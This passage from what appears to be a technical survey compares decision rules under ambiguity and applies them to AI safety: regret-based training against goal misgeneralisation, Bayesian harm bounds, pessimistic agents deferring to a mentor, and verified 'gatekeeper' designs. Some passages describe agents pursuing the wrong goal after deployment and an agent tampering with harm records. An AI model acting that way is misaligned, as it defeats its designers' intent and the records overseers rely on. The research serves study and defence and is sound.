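$$\sum_k \hat p_k \log\frac{\hat p_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{e}.$$

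The left-hand side measures how far $p$ is from the observed shares, so the set widens as $e$ falls. When Löhr and colleagues increasingly degraded images of blood cells, the sets from their method grew substantially as the classifier's accuracy fell, while those from rival methods barely grew. The method uses a trained network to measure resemblance, so it can still produce a narrow set if the network wrongly rates a new input as similar to familiar ones. Löhr and colleagues list this dependence on the network among the method's limitations.

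This approach partly answers the complaint about arbitrary divisions, because the evidence sets a range for every estimated probability. If the jackpot in the Game of Drawers had come up 100 times in 10,000 recorded draws, a threshold of $\alpha = 0.1$ would keep jackpot probabilities from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Drawer A would then be worth nearly −$200 in the worst case, and the planner would open B.

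Löhr and colleagues used a simulated driving task to test what a set of models adds to a single best estimate. A short route crosses three hazardous cells. It does better on average than a safe detour, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives, which fits a 10% chance of crashing in each cell. The agents plan from records with only a few observations of each hazardous cell. Until a crash appears in the records, the best estimate of the crash probability is zero, and an agent that uses this estimate takes the short route even if it judges routes by their worst outcomes. Five observations of a cell include no crash 59% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a likelihood-based set would still allow a crash probability of up to 37% after five safe observations. The agent with credal sets never crashed, however many observations it had.

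The agent's rule in this task was stricter than maxmin expected utility because it considered only the largest losses. A plain maxmin planner would take the short route once the data showed that it was better on average. The experiment therefore supports keeping a set of models while data are scarce, but it is weaker evidence about which rule to use with that set. An agent using the stricter rule would also open drawer B even if it knew the jackpot odds exactly, because A scores −1,000 and B scores 2 when judged by the worst 5% of results.

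A likelihood threshold can remove an extreme model only if the data can test it. If $M_3$ predicts a flood every other day on average, a week without one has a probability of less than 1% under that model, and the threshold removes it. If $M_3$ predicts a flood only after a new reservoir opens next month, it fits the past data perfectly and stays in the set. The threshold has no effect on the second robot's 30, because a model's fit doesn't depend on what the designers value.

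The rule used to narrow the set also matters. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) examines a related method called the alpha-cut rule. After each observation, the rule discards every distribution that gave the observation less than $\alpha$ times the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave it. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.75 and applies the rule to a coin about which nothing is known. If the first toss lands heads, the range of plausible chances of heads narrows from 0 to 1 down to 0.75 to 1, which already rules out a fair coin. After another 199 heads, the range is still 0.75 to 1, whereas a Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely would give heads a probability of 99.5%.

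The range stops narrowing because the rule compares probabilities one toss at a time, and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time passes every comparison. A planner that compared the likelihood of all 200 tosses together, as ordinary relative likelihood does, would keep only chances of heads above 99.8%.

The alpha-cut rule can also make a planner's beliefs depend on which bet it is considering. Peden and colleagues describe an agent that, after three heads and one tail, gives heads a probability of at least 0.736 when it considers a bet on heads, and tails at least 0.721 when it considers a bet on tails. If a ticket on either side costs 0.6 and pays 1, the agent buys both and is certain to lose 0.2. Their agent gives a weight of 3/4 to each bet's best expected value and 1/4 to its worst, but a maxmin planner with the same beliefs would also buy both tickets, because even its lowest probability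 for each bet is above the price of 0.6. If the maxmin planner applied the same threshold to all four tosses and used one set for both bets, it would put the chance of heads between 0.57 and 0.89 and buy neither ticket.

In both kinds of cut, the designers' choice of how finely to divide the outcomes affects which models survive, which is a flaw. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a single roll rules out a fair six-sided die, because it gives each face a probability of only 1/6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a single roll rules out a fair twenty-sided die. Peden and colleagues compare the alpha-cut rule with a method that uses confidence intervals and divides the permitted error rate by the number of outcomes. After one roll of a six-sided die that lands on 3, that method keeps every model that gives a 3 a probability of at least 8.3%, including the fair die. The correction for the optimizer's curse is similar,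 since a planner that searches more plans needs a lower threshold.

### Weighting models instead of excluding them

A threshold gives a model full influence or none. Several other rules avoid such a sharp edge. The oldest, the Hurwicz criterion, scores a plan by $h$ times its highest expected utility plus $1-h$ times its lowest. Smooth ambiguity gives each model a weight $w_i$ and scores a plan by

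$$\sum_i w_i\,\varphi\big(EU_i(a)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is a curve that flattens as it rises, so a shortfall under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. Variational preferences keep the minimum but add a penalty $c_i \ge 0$ for relying on an implausible model:

$$\min_i \big[\,EU_i(a) + c_i\,\big].$$

A penalty of zero keeps a model fully in the set, and a very large one removes it.

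The table applies each rule to the robot. The Hurwicz row uses $h = 1/4$, and the smooth row uses $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x/10}$. Rows that use weights assign the same weight to every entry on the list. The variational row uses penalties of 0 for $M_1$, 5 for $M_2$ and 120 for the flood. Bold type marks a change from the first column.

| Rule | Original models | M2 listed twice | Flood model added | 30 added under M2 |
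|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Shortcut | **Main road** | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Maxmin expected utility | Stay | Stay | **Shortcut** | **Shortcut** |
| Hurwicz criterion | Stay | Stay | **Shortcut** | **Shortcut** |
| Smooth ambiguity | Main road | **Stay** | **Shortcut** | **Shortcut** |
| Variational preferences | Main road | Main road | Main road | **Shortcut** |
| Minimax regret | Main road | Main road | Main road | Main road |

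Mixing in the best case makes the planner less pessimistic but no less sensitive to extreme models, because the most optimistic model now matters too. It can also lead to bad bets. In one example from Peden and colleagues, a coin has landed heads eight times in nine tosses. A ticket on heads costs 0.7, a ticket on tails costs 0.3, and the winning ticket pays 1. A Bayesian who started by treating every bias as equally likely gives heads a probability of 0.82 and bets on heads. An agent with $h = 3/4$ and a very wide starting set still allows any chance of heads from 8% to 98%, and it bets on tails. A maxmin planner with the same set would decline both bets. Over many simulated games, the agent with $h = 3/4$ did as well as the Bayesian when the coin was moderately biased and worse when the coin landed on one side 90% of the time. The alpha-cut rule didn't noticeably improve the agent's results.

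Smooth ambiguity lets a designer reduce a model's influence by reducing its weight, but if the planner is strongly averse to ambiguity, a model with a small weight can still determine the choice. With the curve used in the table, the robot still crosses the yard when the flood model has a weight of 1%, and chooses the main road again when the weight is one in a million. Using weights also brings back the problem of duplicates, which a single prior has too. The designer must supply the curve as well as the weights a Bayesian would need.

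Variational preferences handle both the duplicate and the flood, provided someone sets a large enough penalty for the flood. The added payment can still change the planner's choice, because in the formula, adding 30 to every plan's payoff under $M_2$ has the same effect as raising $M_2$'s penalty by 30. We therefore can't tell from the planner's choices whether the company earns more under $M_2$ or the designers find $M_2$ less plausible.

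None of these rules removes the need to decide which uncertainty belongs inside a model and which lies between models. Even smooth ambiguity, which assigns weights to everything, treats the two differently, because it averages within each model before applying the curve. A planner with a single prior doesn't have to make this decision, because it gives a plan the same score whether the chance of a jam appears inside one model or as uncertainty between two, as long as the overall odds are the same. It still has to get those odds from somewhere. Minimax regret chooses the main road in every column, but its choice can depend on which other plans are on the list.

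## Minimax regret: a rival rule, tested on training environments

Minimax regret kept the delivery robot on the main road no matter how its designers reformulated the problem. Savage (1951) proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* as a replacement for Wald's worst-case rule. He pointed out that the losses in Wald's examples already measured how far each choice fell short of the best one. Minimizing the worst-case loss leads to strange choices when the losses include harm that no choice can prevent.

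### What regret leaves out

Staying at the depot guarantees 4, and none of the robot's three plans is worth more than 4 under $M_2$, so nothing that helps only under $M_1$ can improve the guarantee. Suppose the robot could get a perfect report on which model is right by giving up 1 unit of value. It would then take the shortcut under $M_1$, for a value of 21, and stay at the depot under $M_2$, for a value of 3. A maxmin planner refuses the report because 3 is less than 4. A planner that follows minimax regret accepts it, because getting the report has a regret of 1 under each model, while the main road's largest regret is 13. A model that makes every plan equally terrible leaves a maxmin planner with a tie, but it does not affect the minimax-regret choice because every plan has a regret of 0 under it.

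Randomising between the shortcut and the main road cuts the robot's largest expected regret from 13 to 7.28. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $q$, its expected regret is $13(1-q)$ under $M_1$ and $14q + 2(1-q)$ under $M_2$. The first falls as $q$ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at $q = 0.44$. As with Raiffa's coin, the benefit disappears once the robot sees the result, because it then holds a plan with a largest regret of 13 or 14 and would prefer to randomise again.

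Savage (1972) turned away from minimax rules in the later edition of his book on the foundations of statistics. He listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school and held that careful study leads back to personal probabilities.

### A plan that changes the choice without being chosen

The standard objection to minimax regret is that making a new plan available can change the planner's decision even if it doesn't choose that plan. Suppose the robot learns of a towpath worth −5 under $M_1$ and 22 under $M_2$.

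| Plan | Value under M1 | Value under M2 | Largest regret without the towpath | Largest regret with the towpath | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 22 | −10 | 14 | 32 | −10 |
| Main road | 9 | 2 | **13** | 20 | 2 |
| Stay | 4 | 4 | 18 | **18** | **4** |
| Towpath | −5 | 22 | n/a | 27 | −5 |

The best result under $M_2$ rises from 4 to 22, which adds 18 to every old plan's regret there. The main road's largest regret rises from 13 to 20. Staying already had a regret of 18 under $M_1$ and now has the same under $M_2$, so its largest regret is still 18, and the robot stays. Adding the towpath therefore changes the robot's choice from the main road to staying, even though the robot does not take the towpath.

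Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954. His condition requires that a plan that is best on a long list also be best on any shorter list that includes it. Minimax regret breaks this condition here, because staying is the best of the four plans but not of the original three. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1954) uses a similar condition, that adding a plan must not change how the others rank. Maxmin expected utility satisfies both conditions, because a plan's lowest value does not depend on the other plans. But Milnor also requires that adding the same amount to every plan's payoff under one model not change the ranking, and minimax regret satisfies this condition while maxmin expected utility does not.

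Randomising does not remove the problem. With the towpath available, the robot would take the shortcut 46% of the time and the towpath otherwise, so the new plan is at least used. But suppose the new plan is instead worth −20 under $M_1$ and 14 under $M_2$. The robot then never takes it, yet adding it still cuts the probability of the shortcut from 44% to 4%.

A defender of minimax regret can reply that regret should depend on what the planner could have done. If $M_2$ is right, a robot on the main road falls only 2 short of the best available result when the towpath is not an option, but 20 short when it is. An owner who will judge the robot against the best available result has reason to care about that difference. This reply is convincing when the list of plans contains everything the robot can do, but less so for a planner that searches. The list then contains only the plans the search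 happened to try, so a longer search can change the robot's choice by finding a plan that the robot will not use.

Nordbrock (1974) tried to repair the rule in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*. He listed eight properties that a rational criterion should have and noted that none of the common criteria has them all. A repeated version of minimax regret has all eight, but only for problems that meet certain conditions, and his examples show that those conditions are necessary.

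### Changing the plan without any news

A planner that minimises regret can abandon its plan without learning anything, whereas the maxmin planner in Ellsberg's urn did so after hearing an announcement. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, give the example of a student whose exam in two days may be easy or hard. Each day of play is worth 2. If the exam is hard, the student also gains 5 by studying on both days or loses 3 by never studying.

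| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret on day one | Largest regret on day two, remaining plans only | Largest regret on day two, all three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 5 | 4 | no longer possible | no longer possible |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | **3** | 2 | **3** |
| Play both days | 4 | 1 | 4 | **1** | 4 |

On the first day the student plays, intending to study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops studying on both days from the comparison, the best result for a hard exam falls from 5 to 2, and playing again has the smaller regret. She then plays on both days, a plan she rejected on the first day. A student who followed maxmin expected utility would study on the second day as planned, because the lowest value is 2 for that plan and 1 for playing on both days, whichever day she compares them.

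The remedy is to keep comparing against plans that are no longer possible. Halpern and Leung prove that a planner that does this never reverses its preferences if it receives no news. To avoid reversals when it does receive news, it must still compare against the lost plans, and its probabilities must also satisfy a condition similar to rectangularity. Halpern and Leung also report Takashi Hayashi's result that if a planner drops lost plans and stays consistent, it must hold a single probability distribution at every moment after the first, which makes it an ordinary Bayesian from then on.

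Minimax regret also gives little guidance on what to do after the data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) mentions a regulator that publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial met every condition. If the regulator starts with every possible prior and updates each one, it learns nothing from data that are possible in every state, because the updated set still contains every probability distribution over the states. Lim and Park show that a Bayesian who started from the least favourable prior would still follow the published rule after almost any data. They suggest asking whether anyone would find that prior reasonable. When the robot can randomise among its three plans, the least favourable prior gives $M_1$ a probability of 0.48. Once the towpath is available, that probability rises to 0.54, although the robot has no new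 evidence about the yard.

They also propose criteria that avoid the reversal. The planner assigns probabilities to the data it might see, but not to the hidden states. It decides in advance how it will choose after each result, perhaps by the worst case over a confidence region, and can then work backwards from those later choices. This still requires some prior probabilities, but only for results that an experienced researcher may have seen before.

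### From models to mazes

The main test of minimax regret in AI is in training. Reinforcement learning programs often train in many versions of a simulated environment, called levels. A level corresponds to a model in the robot's table, and a policy corresponds to a plan. Standard training maximises the average return (total discounted reward) over randomly generated levels.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when few training levels distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. A simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour in nearly every maze. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a program keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The mouse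 would show this if it later entered mazes with the cheese elsewhere and still ran skilfully to the corner.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore produce this mouse, even though it may fail in nearly every maze after deployment. More generally, training that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the share of distinguishing levels.

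Minimax regret rules that policy out, however rare those mazes are in training. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in all of them, and the smallest achievable largest regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze:

$$\max_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The same bound then holds for every mixture of mazes the mouse could meet later.

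This guarantee assumes that the designers can train in levels where the two goals differ, and that the reward there is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. If no available level separates the goals, pursuing either one gives the same regret in every level, so minimax regret cannot be used to choose between them.

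### How the adversary picks levels

Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced regret-based environment design in 2020. One program, the adversary, looks for levels where the learner's regret is high, and the learner trains on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two versions with ordinary random sampling. The first, prioritised level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels:

- It generates new levels at random, runs the current policy in them and estimates its regret.
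- It keeps the levels with the highest estimates and discards the rest.
- It trains the policy only on levels from the store, and then updates their estimates.

The second version, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, so they could produce more of the rare levels with the cheese elsewhere only if one was already stored.

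To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return. In these mazes, an algorithm can compute it from the shortest path. With a discount of 0.999 per step, reaching cheese 20 steps away gives a return of about 0.98, so a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there has a regret of about 0.98. Most environments have no such algorithm, so the adversary must use an estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the highest return that any run had achieved in the level, minus the current policy's average return.

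In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese and every policy earns 0. If the adversary minimises the mouse's return, these mazes are the worst case for every policy, so a policy that fails everywhere has the same guaranteed return as a perfect one. A regret-maximising adversary has no reason to select them, because every policy's regret there is also 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained mice against the plain worst case. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's store were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mice did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from. The unsolvable mazes not only made all plans tie but also took up training time that the mice needed for solvable ones.

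### What the experiments found

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the second, the mouse should reach the cheese but could learn to go to a dish that usually holds it. In the third, the mouse should open chests with keys but could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Most training levels in the third had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rare ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of rare levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

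| Environment | Rare levels needed with random sampling | Results with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | about 1% | Succeeded at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and chests | about 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above 0 with exact regret, but did worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

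With exact regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was of the rare kind. When there were no rare levels, it failed unless its edits could create them. The mice that failed still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than simply being incompetent.

Some of regret-based training's advantage could come from extra computing, since its runs in the first two environments took about 80 minutes, compared with about 40 for random sampling. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this in the dish environment by training with random sampling for up to 1.5 billion steps instead of 200 million. The longer training fixed the problem when 0.1% of levels were rare. At lower shares, random sampling still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps.

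The size of the gap also depends on how they set up the test. They encoded the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, to encourage the mouse to learn the wrong goal. When the dish had only one channel, every method, including random sampling, was somewhat robust. The experiment shows that regret can correct a strong bias towards the wrong goal, but not how often such a bias arises. Even the successful mice handled certain cheese positions badly.

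### When the adversary misjudges regret

The failure with keys and chests shows how much the method depends on its estimate of regret. If no run has scored well in a level, the highest recorded return is low, so the estimated regret is low too, even if an ideal policy would do much better. One lucky run can correct the estimate in a maze with a single piece of cheese, but lucky runs are much less likely when a level has only three chests and the mouse must bring a key to each. ACCEL's greater freedom then made the problem worse, because it had more ways to fill its store with levels that only appeared to have high regret.

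Later work confirms that this difficulty is general. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. They propose a new estimate and a generator that gets feedback more often while it builds a level. Together these consistently outperform existing methods, by a wider margin in larger environments. They aimed for general competence, so it is an open question whether the new estimate would also prevent goal misgeneralisation.

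*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of regret, favouring levels that the learner solves sometimes but not reliably. A common score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. This removes the need to know the best possible return, but it could miss levels where the learner pursues the wrong goal. If a mouse keeps running to the corner and reaches the cheese only once in 100 attempts, the level's learnability is about 0.01, far below the maximum of 0.25, while the mouse's regret is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet studied such methods for goal misgeneralisation.

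### When the largest regret cannot fall

Even when regret is calculated exactly, it can direct training to the wrong levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. It can do no better than choose at random, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in both mazes.

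Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing. Regret there cannot exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing the T-mazes, each half the time, although the learner has nothing left to learn from them. A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze has a maximum regret of 1, the lowest any policy can achieve. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. It resembles the problem with unsolvable mazes, except that the adversary now gets stuck on levels where every policy must fall short of the ideal, rather than levels where every policy earns little.

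The guarantee for the mouse required it to see the whole maze. When the learner cannot see which level it is in, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which adds the difference between the lowest achievable maximum regret and the regret that is unavoidable after deployment. For a learner trained with the T-mazes and deployed in ordinary ones, that difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so the bound allows a loss of 1 in mazes where the most anyone can lose is 0.9. Like the learner in the T-mazes, the delivery robot must choose before it knows which model is right, and its regret cannot fall below 7.28. The mouse experiments therefore support regret more as a way to choose training levels than as a rule for choosing under ambiguity.

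Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. Once the learner has reached its lowest regret in the T-mazes, their algorithm, ReMiDi, holds the learner's behaviour fixed for everything it might observe there. The adversary must then choose from the remaining levels, and the learner minimises its largest regret over those. Each round keeps the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret on the levels that remain. ReMiDi did significantly better than standard regret-based training where unavoidable regret was high. The full procedure ends only when the adversary has sampled every level, which Beukman and colleagues accept is infeasible in practice.

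## Safety checks that must pass under every plausible model

A planner can also use the worst case only to rule plans out. It rejects every plan whose chance of causing harm is too high under some plausible model, and then chooses among the rest by any rule it likes, including ordinary expected utility. If $C$ is the set of plausible models and $\ell$ is the highest acceptable chance of harm, plan $a$ passes when

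$$\max_{P \in C} P(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \ell.$$

The planner rejects any plan that exceeds the limit under any plausible model. Once a plan is below the limit under all of them, the planner gains nothing by making it safer, whereas a maxmin planner will give up any amount of average performance for a slightly better worst case.

Suppose a safety check limits the chance of harm to 1%, and a plan's chance of harm is 0.1%, 0.5% or 4% under three models with posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%. The weighted average is 0.09% + 0.045% + 0.04% = 0.175%, so the plan passes if the planner checks the average. It fails if the planner checks the worst case, which is 4%. If the designers first drop every model with a weight below 2%, the worst case falls to 0.5% and the plan passes. Under the worst-case check, the decision therefore depends on whether a model with a weight of 1% counts as plausible.

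### Harm bounds from a Bayesian posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, offer a principled way to set that cut-off. Their learner has a prior over a list of theories, each of which predicts the data and the chance of harm. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps the theory in place $n$ if

$$w_n \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_m,$$

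where $w_n$ is that theory's weight and $\alpha$ is a threshold. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is in the set at every moment. The true chance of harm is then never above the highest chance that any theory in the set gives.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which does not rise on average as data arrive. If three theories start with equal weights, the reciprocal starts at 3. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, which here is 60. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/60, or about 1.67%.

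If the models in the example started with equal weights, a designer who accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails can set the threshold $\alpha$ at 1.5%, which excludes the third model, so the plan passes. A designer who accepts only a 3% chance must keep $\alpha$ below 1%, so the third model stays and the plan fails. A threshold of 2% is too high for either designer.

Bengio and colleagues also prove two upper bounds on the true chance of harm that don't require finding this set. For both, the learner multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm and finds the theory with the largest product. The first bound is that product divided by $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory. The second bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the true chance of harm is then no higher than the chance under the theory with the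 largest product. In the example, that theory is the first model, with a product of 0.90 × 0.1%.

| Check | Chance of harm it reports | Result with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.175% | Pass |
| Highest of all three models | 4% | **Fail** |
| Highest after dropping the third model | 0.5% | Pass |
| Largest product, divided by 1.67% | 5.4% | **Fail** |
| Model with the largest product | 0.1% | Pass |

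The 5.4% figure is higher than any of the models gives, so the bound is valid but too loose to be useful here. The 0.1% figure is dangerous because it may be too low. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and if the third model is true, the real chance of harm is 40 times the reported one.

All these bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. Infra-Bayesians reject that assumption, and Bengio and colleagues list how to work with partial theories as an open problem. To set $\alpha$, the designer also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight, which is tiny when the list is long.

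In their experiment, a program chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward went above a threshold. There were 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.005%. Over 10,000 episodes, values of $\alpha$ near zero prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, while values near 1 rejected few actions and led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the check performed much like the weighted average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average, unless the designer is willing to give up most of the reward.

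The argument for the veto is stronger when the data cannot show what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which "harm" means somebody was hurt with one in which it means somebody was recorded as hurt. The theories make the same predictions until the recording system fails, so no earlier data can favour either one. With a low enough $\alpha$, both stay in the set. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the check can block the first attempt. A weighted average might allow it if the prior strongly favoured the second theory.

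Bengio and colleagues assign a probability to every theory rather than starting from a credal set. Their final check is still equivalent to one over a credal set, because adding mixtures of the surviving theories would not change the worst case.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that uses a similar set of models but follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. This is maxmin expected utility over a set of models chosen by their Bayesian posterior weights. The agent adds models to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total weight exceeds a chosen level. With the weights in the example, the set contains two models at a level of 0.95 and all three at 0.995.

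Cohen and Hutter aim to avoid disasters that the designers cannot describe in advance. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches an ordinary one until the event occurs and predicts zero reward forever after. Until the event occurs, no data can count against this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in its set of plausible models and gives a very low score to any policy that would cause the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, such an agent does not cause an unprecedented event, provided the event is simple enough to compute and the agent's models meet certain conditions.

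An agent this cautious would learn very little alone, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator. Suppose the delivery robot has never crossed the yard. One of its plausible models predicts that the first crossing would be disastrous, so it will not cross. If the mentor crosses safely, the robot can rule out that model. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the chance of it handing over control falls to zero.

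The mentor reduces the drawbacks of caution, but the agent still avoids useful actions that the mentor never tries. The guarantee also depends on what counts as an event. "Crossing the yard in snow" may be unprecedented even if "crossing the yard" is not, and a more pessimistic agent takes account of finer distinctions like this. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might also reduce excessive caution in their own approach.

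### World models with and without credal sets

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable effects, and a verifier checks the system against both. The result can be a proof, an upper limit on the chance of failure, or an estimate that converges to the right answer with more computation.

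The designs may use one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the world model supplies a set of distributions for each state and action. According to a note, this set may be a credal set or contain just one distribution. When a design uses credal sets, the separate set for each state and action resembles the rectangular sets in robust planning, and can make the verifier too cautious for the same reason.

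Sets of models are most useful for describing people. An accurate probabilistic model of human behaviour would be very hard to build and understand, so designers can instead list the ways a person might behave and require the system to be safe under each one.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues account for errors in the model with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is safe under the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

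Dalrymple (2024) went further towards credal sets in *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a research programme at the British government research agency ARIA. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another system act only if it could verify that the action met agreed safety limits. AI models would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs, which a simple program would check. If verification failed, a more cautious backup policy would take over.

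Dalrymple wanted one mathematical framework for both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities. His candidate was a convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, a structure that Kosoy and Appel had reached independently. The verifier could then search for the worst way to resolve the uncertainty that the probabilities don't cover. Credal sets are central to the plan, though Dalrymple included this part in a list of research questions, not as a finished method.

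### The change of course in 2026

A general gatekeeper is no longer the programme's first aim. ARIA (2025) said in November 2025 that it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part because it expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's new thesis from May, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann, the programme director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

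The programme now puts cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027. The new thesis keeps the aim of representing both kinds of uncertainty, but it places models with imprecise probabilities among the harder cases the programme hopes to reach. Starting with software makes the worst case easier to justify, because engineers can often define every permitted input to a program exactly, while nobody can list with the same confidence everything a hospital's patients or a city's drivers might do. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

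### The three objections to a veto

Decision theorists have less reason to call a veto irrational than they have with a maxmin ranking, because a designer who limits the chance of harm to 1% does not have to claim that every plan below the limit is better than every plan above it. A veto can still break the sure-thing principle, which says that changing an outcome two plans share should not reverse the choice between them. In an example with Ellsberg's urn and an unrealistically high limit of 70%, plan A causes harm if the ball is red, plan B causes harm if it is black, and A is slightly more useful. A's chance of harm is 1/3 and B's is at most 2/3, so both pass and the planner chooses A. If both plans also cause harm when the ball is yellow, B's chance is exactly 2/3 but A's could be as high as 1, so A fails and the planner chooses B.

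A safety check can also block a plan that it approved earlier. Under a limit of 5%, the robot at the gate is allowed to plan to cross whatever the light shows, because both its models put the chance of a blocked yard at 2%. Once the light turns green, prior-by-prior updating raises that chance to 99% under one model, and the check stops the robot. The rule from Bengio and colleagues avoids this if the models start with equal weights, because the green light cuts that model's weight to 1%. With $\alpha$ at 2%, which is low enough here for a 95% guarantee, the rule drops that model and the robot crosses.

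The guarantee covers all moments at once, so checking repeatedly does not weaken it. But the risk of a whole plan can exceed the limit set for each action. If each of 25 actions independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. Stopping partway can be harmful too, so the verifier should check the whole plan together with what the machine will do if a later check fails.

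The choice of models still matters just as much, as the third model in the example shows. A veto does remove one form of this problem. Adding 30 to every plan's earnings under one model changed the maxmin choice, but it cannot change a plan's chance of causing harm. Duplicated models, however, become a problem again. A model with a weight of 3% stays in the set if the threshold is 2%. If the designers replace it with two nearly identical versions at 1.5% each, both drop out, and a plan that the original model would have vetoed may pass.

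### Doing nothing is also a plan

Rejecting a plan is safe only if the alternative is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so a system needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Designers have to assess that backup under the same models as the plan.

Suppose the plan in the example is to let an AI system operate a flood barrier. Without the plan, the chance of harm is 0.2%, 1% and 9% under the three models. The plan is vetoed because its chance of harm is 4% under the third model, but this leaves the town with a 9% chance under that model. The plan is safer under all three models, so rejecting it cannot be the cautious choice.

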